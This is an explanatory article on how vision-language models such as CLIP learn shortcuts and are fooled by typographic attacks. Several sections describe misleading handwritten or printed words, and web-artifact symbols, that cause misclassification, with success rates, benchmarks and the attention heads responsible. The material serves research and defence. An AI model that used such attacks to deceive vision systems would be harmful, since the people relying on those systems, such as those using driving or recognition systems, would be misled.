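# Spurious cues and typographic attacks in vision-language models

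## How does a model trained on captions recognise an object, and what is a spurious cue?

Vision-language models are machine-learning systems that relate pictures to text. The best-known early example is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. It learned from about 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied each one. Before CLIP, image recognition relied mostly on supervised classifiers, which are trained to assign each image a label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 categories of the benchmark dataset ImageNet. CLIP instead lets the user type in candidate labels, which it ranks by how well they fit the picture.

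Models of both kinds can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Photographs of cows usually contain grass, and photographs of products often contain the product's name. A model that relies on the grass or the name will score well on these photographs but fail on a cow on a beach or an apple with a false label. OpenAI named the use of false labels to fool a model a "typographic attack" two months after releasing CLIP, and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

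### Contrastive training

CLIP is an image-text encoder made of two networks, one for images and one for sentences. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and sentence embeddings have the same length, so they share one space, and training places matching pairs close together in it. Google's SigLIP and its successor, SigLIP 2, are also image-text encoders.

A training step starts with a batch of *N* images and their *N* captions. The encoders produce an embedding for each image and each caption and scale them all to length 1. The cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of image *i* and caption *j* is then the product of the two lists, entry by entry, summed. It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The batch yields an *N*-by-*N* table of such numbers, with the true pairs on the diagonal and mismatches everywhere else.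 The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption, out of all *N* captions, given image *i*. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the correct image given caption *i*. Averaging the two makes the loss symmetric. Training lowers the loss by moving each image closer to its own caption and further from the other captions in the batch.

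The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in cosine affect the probabilities. CLIP learns τ along with its other parameters, and 1/τ, called the logit scale, is about 100 in the released models. In practice, cosines between pictures and sentences fall in a narrow range, so without this scaling the probabilities would all be nearly equal.

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the model, puts the number of competing captions at 32,768. Random guessing among that many gives a loss of about 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,768. Batches have stayed at this size: according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion image-text examples in batches of 32,000. (The SigLIP models use a variant of the loss that scores every pair separately as a match or a mismatch.)

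OpenAI had first tried to train a model that wrote out the caption for each image. In small and medium-sized experiments, the contrastive task was 4 to 10 times more efficient at reaching a given accuracy on ImageNet. Part of the gain plausibly comes from the task being easier, since the model only has to tell the right caption apart from the others in its batch. Any visible feature that singles out the right caption lowers the loss, so the model doesn't have to link the word "bear" to the pixels that show a bear. If the photograph shows a polar bear on ice, most of the other captions will be about things like weddings, cars and kitchens, and the ice rules those out as well as the bear does. Relying on the ice would raise the loss only if the batch also included a caption about something else found on ice, such as a penguin or an icebreaker. Larger batches are more likely to include such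 captions, which puts some pressure on the model to represent the bear itself, but how much depends on what people happen to photograph and write.

### Zero-shot classification

A trained image-text encoder can sort images into categories it wasn't trained to classify, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each label into a prompt template, typically "a photo of a …", because the model learned from captions rather than single nouns. The text encoder embeds each sentence, and the model chooses the label whose sentence embedding is closest to the image embedding. The exponential formula used in training can also give each label a probability, with the candidate labels replacing the batch of captions.

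A small change in one cosine can reverse a confident answer, as this example with invented cosines and a logit scale of 100 shows. Suppose a photograph of an apple has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.24 with "a photo of an iPod". Multiplied by 100, these become 27 and 24. The gap of 3 makes the apple $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable as the iPod, or about 95% to 5%. Now someone attaches a note reading "iPod" to the apple, which raises the second cosine by 0.05 to 0.29 and leaves the first unchanged. The iPod now leads by 2, which makes it $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as the apple, and the model reports an iPod with about 88% confidence.

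| | Cosine, apple | Cosine, iPod | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apple | 0.27 | 0.24 | about 95% apple |
| Apple with the note | 0.27 | 0.29 | about 88% iPod |

The percentages depend only on the differences between the candidates' cosines. Cosines of 0.10 and 0.07 would also have given 95% apple, although neither sentence would then describe the picture well. The list of labels is therefore part of the classifier. OpenAI reported that when the list mixed race categories with offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", CLIP assigned about 32.3% of images of people aged 20 or under to the offensive terms. Adding the label "child" reduced this to about 8.7%. The wording of the templates also affects the results, and finding a good template can take trial and error.

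### Spurious cues and shortcuts

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the object what it is. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when that correlation breaks. A spurious cue in the data does not guarantee that the model will learn a shortcut. For example, a model can train on thousands of images of cows on grass and still respond to the animal rather than the grass.

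Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated the idea with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but guessed at random when the positions changed, because it had learned the locations. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) all separated the two classes in the training data. Testing which of these rules a model has learned requires images that deliberately break the correlation between them. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises objects as intended if the test set was drawn in the same way as the training set.

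Whether we should call a cue spurious also depends on the task. Grass is real evidence of cows. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people, too, respond faster to objects in their expected surroundings, though missing context affects their performance much less than it affects that of models. A name printed on a box may be the best available evidence of what is inside, but relying on it is an error when the task is to identify the object shown and the name is false.

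Backgrounds are the best-documented shortcut of supervised classifiers. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, using nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. ImageNet-trained models were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on backgrounds from a random class than on backgrounds from the object's own class. Both sets of images were pasted together, so clumsy editing cannot explain the gap. Models trained on backgrounds alone still reached 40–50% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%. When the researchers searched for the worst background for each object, 87.5% of the objects had at least one that made a classifier predict the background's class. More accurate models lost less when the background changed, but the problem has not gone away. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and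 Roig (2026) tested 35 models on objects placed in increasingly unrelated scenes. Accuracy fell steadily, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the most to the least related scenes, and CLIP followed the same trend.

Texture is the other classic example of a spurious cue. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, only 22.1%. When the researchers retrained the same architecture on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to rely on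 shape, but it mostly relies on texture when trained on ordinary ImageNet, where texture predicts the label well.

### Why captions were expected to help

If a model's shortcuts depend on its training data, different data might remove them. Captions cover far more concepts than a list of 1,000 labels, and the web contains drawings, cartoons and odd scenes as well as tidy photographs of objects. OpenAI also conjectured that supervised models "cheat" by optimising for the benchmark, like a student who revises only from past exam papers. CLIP could not do this on ImageNet because it was tested without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

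The results at the time seemed to strongly support this. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples, and it closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the shortfall that models show on harder or unusual versions of the test. OpenAI reported that CLIP beat existing systems on datasets including ObjectNet, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet Rendition, which between them vary pose and setting and replace photographs with drawings, cartoons and statues. OpenAI also fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. This raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost 10% but brought no average improvement on seven other datasets meant to measure robustness, so the extra accuracy was apparently specific to ImageNet.

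That experiment supports a narrower conclusion than many readers drew. A model that never trains on ImageNet's labels cannot learn their quirks, but it can learn the quirks of the web, which tests derived from ImageNet are poorly suited to detect. Geirhos and colleagues had warned a year earlier that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude. A result in OpenAI's announcement also hinted at this problem. CLIP read digital text well but reached only 88% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people, and OpenAI attributed this to a lack of such images in the training data. Researchers went on to dispute whether language itself or just the breadth of the data made CLIP robust.

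### Inside the image encoder

The most widely used versions of CLIP process images with a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a position embedding to record where the patch came from. The model also adds a class token to the sequence, a vector that corresponds to no part of the image but gathers information from all the patches as the sequence passes through the layers. In CLIP, a final linear map turns the class token into the image embedding. SigLIP models have no class token and pool the patches at the end instead.

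Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every position. The comparison gives weights that sum to 1, and the head copies in a blend of the positions' content in those proportions. One head may bring information to the class token from patches with fur, while another brings information from patches with letters. The "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in total), and the "Large" model has 24 layers of 16 (384 in total). Each layer adds its output to the existing content at a position instead of overwriting it, so the final class token is, up to a normalisation, a sum of contributions from separate heads and from the small networks between the attention steps. Researchers can measure one head's contribution, or delete it and see what changes.

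A vision transformer can also misclassify an object that many of its patches identify correctly. In one trained as a supervised classifier, Bersch and colleagues found errors in which many patches pointed to the correct object but the class token moved away from it in the last layer. Re-ranking the answers using the patches recovered up to 5.7 percentage points of accuracy, although the team measured this on the same images it had used to design the procedure.

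### From encoder to chat model

An image-text encoder can only score sentences that someone supplies. A multimodal chat model writes its own: it is a language model that takes images as input, usually through a vision encoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set out a simple recipe with their model LLaVA. They fed the image to CLIP and took the vectors at the individual patches, not the single image embedding. A trainable matrix *W* then converted each patch vector into a visual token, a vector of the same size as the ones the language model uses for words:

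$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ stands for CLIP's patch features and $H_v$ for the visual tokens. These go into the language model's input together with the words of the user's question.

Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first adjusted only *W*, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the language model could produce the captions from the visual tokens. They then adjusted *W* and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning. CLIP stayed frozen throughout, so the language model could not recover anything that CLIP's patch features failed to record. But a chat model of this design does not use the class token, so an error that arises only in that token does not necessarily carry over to the chat model.

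Current systems refine this design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that starts from SigLIP 2 and is trained further. A small network merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token, and extra connections feed features from several encoder layers into the language model. Developers have a practical reason to keep caption-trained encoders. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) reports that the chat model learned more slowly when DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone, replaced a language-aligned one. Versions of SigLIP 2 also hold the top places in the rankings of *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Chat models can therefore inherit weaknesses that their encoders acquired in contrastive training.

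Some recent models have no separate vision encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family in which most members use a frozen vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters, while the 12-billion-parameter model projects raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave this model the same photographs with a matching caption, a wrong caption or no caption. The caption hardly affected the representation of the image through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, so these layers do much the same job as a separate encoder. However, they are trained without a contrastive loss, so they may not share CLIP's shortcuts.

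A chat model, with or without an encoder, writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the image, the question and the words already written, but the image need not have much influence. For example, a language model can say that a banana is yellow from general knowledge alone. A model's language prior is the answer it would give from the wording of the question and general knowledge, without using the image. LLaVA's second training stage shows how similar answers based on text can be to answers based on images. GPT-4 composed the 158,000 examples for that stage from captions and the coordinates of objects, and never received the images.

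## How often does written text override the object in the picture?

The apple with the false label comes from an experiment in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), in which Goh, Olah and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on everyday objects and gave CLIP the photographs. When a Granny Smith apple carried a note reading "iPod", the model classified it as an iPod. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was using text to classify images, and he suggested attacking it this way. A few photographs can't show how often the attack works, so the team also built an automated test.

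### The first attack experiments

The automated test used 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. Goh and colleagues overlaid the same word on each image eight times, keeping the font and positions fixed. They counted an attack as a success if the model's top answer became the target class, and they did not count images that the model had already put in that class. The model was a mid-sized CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, and it classified 74.2% of the unaltered images correctly. In one example, the model's top answer for a photograph of a Chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. After the researchers added the word "pizza", the model gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

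The most successful attacks reached 97% while changing only about 7% of the pixels. Success varied a lot with the target, as these four cases show:

| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

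These rates apply when the attacker can choose the word. The team found some of the words by looking for neurons in the model that responded to text, and the rest by searching ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked well. Presumably, the attack would succeed less often with a word picked at random, or with a word written once instead of eight times.

The success rates come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features with ImageNet's labels. The probe doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so the written word must change the image features themselves. The attack therefore doesn't depend on comparing the image with a sentence that contains the same word. "Meow" and the dollar signs moved many images into the intended class even though they aren't class names.

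Goh and colleagues considered their results competitive with those for adversarial patches, although the two attacks had been tried on different models. An adversarial patch is a printed sticker that makes a network misclassify the object it is stuck to, for example as a toaster. An attacker has to run an optimisation procedure to design a patch, but can create a typographic attack by guessing a suitable word.

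Goh and colleagues also compared CLIP's errors with the Stroop effect in psychology. People who have to name the colour of the ink are slower and make more mistakes when the ink spells the name of another colour, such as "green" written in red. CLIP had a very high error rate when classifying pictures of this kind by colour. The researchers noted that, unlike people, the model can't slow down to compensate. The comparison is limited because people in a Stroop experiment are told to ignore the word, whereas CLIP receives no such instruction, only a list of candidate labels, one of which matches the word's meaning perfectly.

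### Photographs of real handwriting

Text pasted onto an image file is sharper and more regular than text on a sticky note, so several groups photographed real objects with misleading labels. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) did this to test a defence in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, so their set is narrow, with 20 objects and 8 attack words. The PAINT set is named after the model-repair method that Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested on typographic attacks, among other problems, in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, found both sets too small and made RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs. The largest and most varied set is SCAM (Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models), which Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) present in *SCAM*.

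| Test set | Photographs | Objects | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

Dataset size matters because the models often score near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. At that level, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way with 110 photographs and about 3 points with 1,162. The true margins are wider when many photographs share an object or a word. With only eight attack words, a model's weakness for one of them can shift the result. Materzyńska and colleagues reported that CLIP named the right object in 49.4% of their photographs. Azuma and Matsui measured 43.3% on the same set, in which they counted 171 images.

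### How SCAM works

Nine contributors took SCAM's photographs with nine different smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object next to a single sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase. The words include everyday nouns such as "knife" and "honey", and terms relevant to self-driving cars, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". The 1,162 photographs contain 1,147 different pairs of object and word.

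Every photograph exists in three versions. The handwritten version is the original. For the clean version, Westerhoff and colleagues painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. For the synthetic version, they put the same word back in a standard computer font, matching the colour of the original ink. The blank note covers as much of the scene as the written one, so any difference in accuracy between the clean and handwritten versions must come from the writing.

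The test is zero-shot classification with only two labels, the object and the written word. The correct label for a clock with a note reading "taxi" is "clock". Each label's embedding is an average over 32 prompt templates. Guessing would score 50%, and a score below that means the model chooses the written word more often than the object.

Westerhoff and colleagues ran this test on 99 image-text encoders. Average accuracy was 26 points lower on the handwritten version than on the clean one, and 36 points lower on the synthetic version. A selection shows how much the encoders differ. In their names, B and L stand for Base and Large, bigG stands for a much larger size, and the last number is the patch width in pixels.

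| Encoder | Training data | Clean | Handwritten | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
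| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

The averages understate the problem for encoders accurate enough to be useful. Thirteen of the 99 are weak models that got only 73–91% of the clean photographs right. Handwriting lowered the accuracy of each by less than one point, most likely because they had barely learned to recognize written words. Encoders with more than 90% accuracy on the clean version chose the handwritten word over the object in about 31% of photographs, and the synthetic word in about 43%.

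Westerhoff and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that synthetic attacks are a reliable stand-in for real ones. When handwriting fooled one of the stronger encoders, the computer font fooled it on the same photograph about 95% of the time, so the two attacks exploit the same weakness. But the font also succeeded in many cases where the handwriting failed. A test with typed words will therefore exaggerate how often a real handwritten note would work. It can also change how the models rank. For example, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input does worse than its ViT-B/16 on handwriting but better on the computer font.

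### Which encoders are most vulnerable

OpenAI's original models did worst of the 99. Eight of the nine, all but ViT-B/32, chose the handwritten word more often than the object. Every encoder from other developers chose the object at least 57% of the time. Much of the early work on typographic attacks, including that of Materzyńska and colleagues and of Azuma and Matsui, measured OpenAI's models, so its results shouldn't be taken as typical of image-text encoders in general.

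SigLIP models do better than CLIP models. The versions trained on Google's WebLI dataset scored between 81% and 90% on the handwritten photographs. They differ from CLIP in both training data and loss, so Westerhoff and colleagues also compared SigLIP and CLIP models listed under the same training data, a set of captions in many languages. SigLIP averaged 75.8% in that comparison and CLIP averaged 69.0%. But each average covers only two models, and nearly all of the difference came from the larger pair, where SigLIP scored 73.9% and CLIP scored 61.4%. The smaller models were about one point apart. SigLIP 2, the encoder behind several current chat models, is not among the 99 models tested.

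The evidence on vision transformers and convolutional networks is even weaker. OpenAI's four vision transformers averaged 43.6% and its five convolutional encoders 35.8%, which Westerhoff and colleagues interpret as a sign that transformers are more resilient. Most of this gap is due to ViT-B/32, and without it the transformers average 37.9%.

Encoders with smaller patches also tend to be more vulnerable, which fits that exception. ViT-B/32 cuts an image into a quarter as many patches as ViT-B/16. Handwriting that blurs together inside one large patch may be legible when spread over several small ones. Westerhoff and colleagues compared patch sizes using six models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of web images and captions, but most of those models also differ in size. Pairs of Base models with the same training data make a fairer test, and the paper's full results contain six such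 pairs. In five, the model with smaller patches did worse on the handwritten photographs, by 6 to 21 points. In the sixth, trained on LAION-400M, it did about 5 points better.

Legibility is not the whole explanation, because a higher input resolution also gives each letter more patches but doesn't consistently make models more vulnerable to written text. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 dropped from 40.1% to 33.9% when the input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, but SigLIP's ViT-B/16 improved from 81.0% at 256 pixels to 85.7% at 512. A sharper image makes both the object easier to recognise and the word easier to read, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model.

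Accuracy across the 99 encoders fell as the note took up more of the photograph. The contributors did not systematically vary the note's size while keeping the scene fixed, so other differences between the photographs, such as a less prominent object beside a large note, could explain part of this trend.

The number of parameters, by contrast, shows no clear relation to vulnerability. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the very large ViT-bigG/14 scored 70.9%, between the two Base models. Picking a larger encoder therefore doesn't provide resistance to written words. Training data is a better guide, since ten ViT-B/16 models trained on different datasets scored from 68% to 92%.

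### From two labels to many

Real applications rarely ask a model to choose between the object and the word on the note. They give it tens or thousands of labels, and the written word may or may not be one of them. A two-way score still limits what can happen in the first case. Suppose that $s_o$ is the cosine between the image and the object's label, $s_w$ the cosine between the image and the written word, and $s_k$ the cosine with any label *k* on a longer list that includes both. The model names the object only if

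$$s_o > s_k \quad \text{for every other label } k,$$

and this includes $s_o > s_w$. Every photograph that the model gets right with the long list is therefore one that it also gets right with two labels, provided the prompts are the same. So accuracy with the long list can't exceed two-way accuracy. By the same reasoning, the model can't report the written word more often than it does in the two-way test, because the word has to beat the object in both. The remaining errors go to labels that are neither in the scene nor on the note.

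Results on RTA-100 give a rough idea of how many errors the longer list of labels adds. Azuma and Matsui gave OpenAI's ViT-B/32 every object and every written word in the dataset as candidate labels, and it was right in 47.2% of photographs. Westerhoff and colleagues gave the same model only two labels per photograph, and it was right in 51.4%. On PAINT, the figures were 50.0% and 52.7%. The teams used different prompt templates, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that most errors with the longer list occur in photographs where the written word outscores the object.

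The two-way test is less informative about labels that resemble one another. SCAM pairs objects with unrelated words, and telling a clock from a taxi is so easy that most encoders score above 98% on the clean photographs. Azuma and Matsui tested harder choices by adding wrong class names to images from ten standard datasets and keeping each dataset's full list of labels. ViT-B/32's average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 34.6%, with drops from 62.0% to 39.1% on ImageNet and from 58.7% to 21.0% on a dataset of car models. The drop on cars is probably so large because the correct car model and the alternatives have similar cosines even without the added text, so a small change in the cosines is enough to change the answer.

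The same team found the problem in object detection, where a system has to locate objects as well as name them. They tested RegionCLIP, a detector whose image encoder started as CLIP's and received further training, after adding text inside each object's box. Even when they supplied the correct boxes, so that the system only had to name the contents, its score on the COCO dataset fell from 65.5 to 25.0. (The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100.)

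Written text can lower a model's accuracy even when the written word is not on the list of labels. Materzyńska and colleagues added random strings to ImageNet images, either English words from a list of about 200,000 or meaningless sequences of letters. Almost none of these strings can have been the name of one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, yet CLIP's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 33.0%. Some of that loss may come from letters covering the object, which this experiment can't rule out as SCAM does with its blank notes. However, SCAM can't measure the effect of words outside the label list, because the written word is always one of its two labels.

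Misleading text also doesn't have to spell out the answer that an attacker wants. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* describes a search for other text and graphical symbols that a model associates with a target class through branding common on the web. The attacks worked on five datasets, and some combinations succeeded every time. Attacks found on one model were up to 90% effective on others. Test sets that pair each object with one written label, such as SCAM, don't include these attacks, so a model that scores well on SCAM may still be vulnerable to them.

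## What happens inside the model when it reads text in an image?

The attacks with "meow" and three dollar signs made CLIP assign photographs to classes whose names did not appear in the image. Goh and colleagues traced this to individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder. A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes from the image, and it "fires" when that number is high. Later studies of vision transformers look at attention heads instead, because researchers can switch off a few heads and measure how much the written word's influence drops.

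### Neurons that respond to both pictures and words

OpenAI's best-known example is a "Spider-Man" neuron, which fires for a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book character in costume or in a drawing. In 2005, neuroscientists reported similar neurons in people, which responded to photographs of Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Older vision networks don't seem to have such neurons. For example, a person detector in Inception v1, a supervised classifier, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

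Goh and colleagues used three methods to find out what a neuron responds to. Feature visualisation adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make the neuron fire more. Dataset examples are the images in a large collection that make the neuron fire most, and Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron this way. The third method was to render English words as images and record which words made each neuron fire. The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that each made sense on their own, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

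The dollar signs work by activating neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron and which also fires for piggy banks. The later steps receive only the neuron's value, with no record of whether a picture or writing produced it. If a high value counts as evidence for "piggy bank", writing "$$$" on a photograph of a dog supplies that evidence. Goh and colleagues showed how much a few neurons can matter by building a classifier that used only about three per ImageNet class. The correct class was still among its top five answers for 56.4% of images.

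The same property plausibly helps CLIP recognise drawings, cartoons and statues, since a neuron that fires for every depiction of a thing doesn't depend on photographic detail. OpenAI suggests that this generalisation may explain both part of CLIP's robustness and its vulnerability to written words.

CLIP represents spelling as well as meaning. Some neurons respond to strings such as "-ing", and fire less the more letters one would have to change to get there. But when Goh and colleagues compared the encoder's responses to images of single words, the closest matches were mostly related in meaning. The nearest neighbours of "Xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation". (Some neurons also link regions or groups of people to offensive ideas, a matter for a later section.)

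Single neurons don't account for everything that CLIP recognises. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify their own photographs as taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. Their findings come from CLIP's convolutional encoders. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a neuron in CLIP's vision transformers typically corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. Many neurons also encode the same concept, so removing one reveals little.

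Gandelsman and colleagues found that these neurons have almost no direct effect on the image embedding. They act mainly through later attention heads, which copy their output to the class token. ImageNet accuracy fell to 52.3% when the team replaced the output of all the neurons in one layer with their averages, and to 29.6% when it replaced only the part that reaches the model's output through later heads. Replacing the full output did less damage because later layers received the changed input and partly compensated for it.

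Attention heads are easier to describe. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), by the same three researchers, matched the output of late heads in CLIP's Large model with short texts. The best matches for one head were mostly about the number of people in the picture, such as "Image with five subjects", while those for other heads named places. If some heads specialise in counting or geography, others might specialise in text that appears in images.

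### When the word reaches the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how written words are processed in five vision transformers of increasing size from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They printed a wrong class name at a random place on each image in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so every image had two labels, one for the object and one for the word.

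They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and another to predict the word. These probes can only take weighted sums of the numbers in the token, so if one predicts the word well at some layer, information about the word is easily accessible there.

The object probes improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probes did poorly through the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models. Both kinds of probe improved mostly right after attention steps. The small networks between those steps tended to lower accuracy slightly, apparently because they compress the token's content.

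The abrupt rise shows when the word reaches the class token, but the model may recognise the word several layers earlier in the patches under the letters, which the probes didn't examine. A probe also only needs to tell 100 printed names apart, which it could do from the look of the letters. And a model can contain information that it never uses. The probes therefore narrow the search to attention heads in later layers but don't establish that those heads cause the errors.

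### Finding the heads that carry text

To find the heads, Hufe and colleagues needed images in which they knew where the text was. They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs, where it covered the two lowest rows of patches, and measured how much of each head's attention went there. The typographic attention score of a head *h* adds up one fraction for each image *x*:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in M(x)} a_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} a_{h,t}(x)}$$

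Here $a_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch *t* of image *x* in head *h*, and $M(x)$ is the set of patches with text. The fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that falls on text. On a grid of 14 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would give two rows a share of one seventh, or about 14%. In the Base model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probes began to improve sharply only after the layers containing these heads.

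Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that favours the bottom of every image would also score highly. Hufe and colleagues examined the top-scoring head of the Base model using the images with randomly placed words, and found that this head, at least, responds to text rather than to position. Its total attention to patches was higher when an image contained a printed word. Some of the unaltered images also produced high values, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags.

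A high score only makes a head a candidate. The team went down the ranking and ablated each head in turn, together with the heads it had already selected. Ablating a head meant setting its contribution to the class token to zero while leaving its contributions to the patches unchanged. If this improved accuracy on the images with false names, the team added the head to the selected set, which it calls a circuit. Otherwise it skipped the head. The search ended when accuracy on clean images had fallen a full percentage point below the original model's, or after ten skips in a row.

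A second intervention changes the head's attention by degrees. The class token can attend to itself as well as to the patches, and heads in the circuit seem to use this as an "attention sink", a harmless place to put their attention when there is no text to copy. Hufe and colleagues fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value α and rescaled the rest:

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\alpha,\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*} \rVert}\right]$$

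where $A^{*}$ lists the head's attention to each patch and $\lVert A^{*} \rVert$ is the total. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the class token, 0.3 on patches with letters and 0.1 on other patches. Setting α to 0.2 leaves 0.8 for the patches, which divide it in the same ratio of three to one, so the letters now get 0.6. Setting α to 1 leaves them nothing. Across the dataset, a higher α weakened the attack and a lower α strengthened it. Being able to turn the effect both up and down is better evidence of cause than a single on-off comparison.

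### What switching off the heads does

The circuits are small, with 8 of the 144 heads in the Base model and 24 to 29 heads in each of the larger ones. Hufe and colleagues report that a circuit takes up at most 10.1% of a model's heads, but their totals for the larger models assume 12 heads per layer. The Large model has 16 per layer, so its 29 heads are about 7.6% of the total.

The table gives accuracy on the 100-class images. Word reading is a separate test in which the model matches a picture of text to the right word in a list.

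| Model | Heads off | Clean images, before and after | False name added | Heads switched off | Text blurred instead | Word reading, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 74.4%, 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5%, 25.0% |
| Large | 29 | 79.8%, 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8%, 35.5% |
| H | 24 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5%, 51.3% |
| G | 29 | 83.2%, 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1%, 51.4% |
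| bigG | 26 | 85.1%, 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8%, 54.5% |

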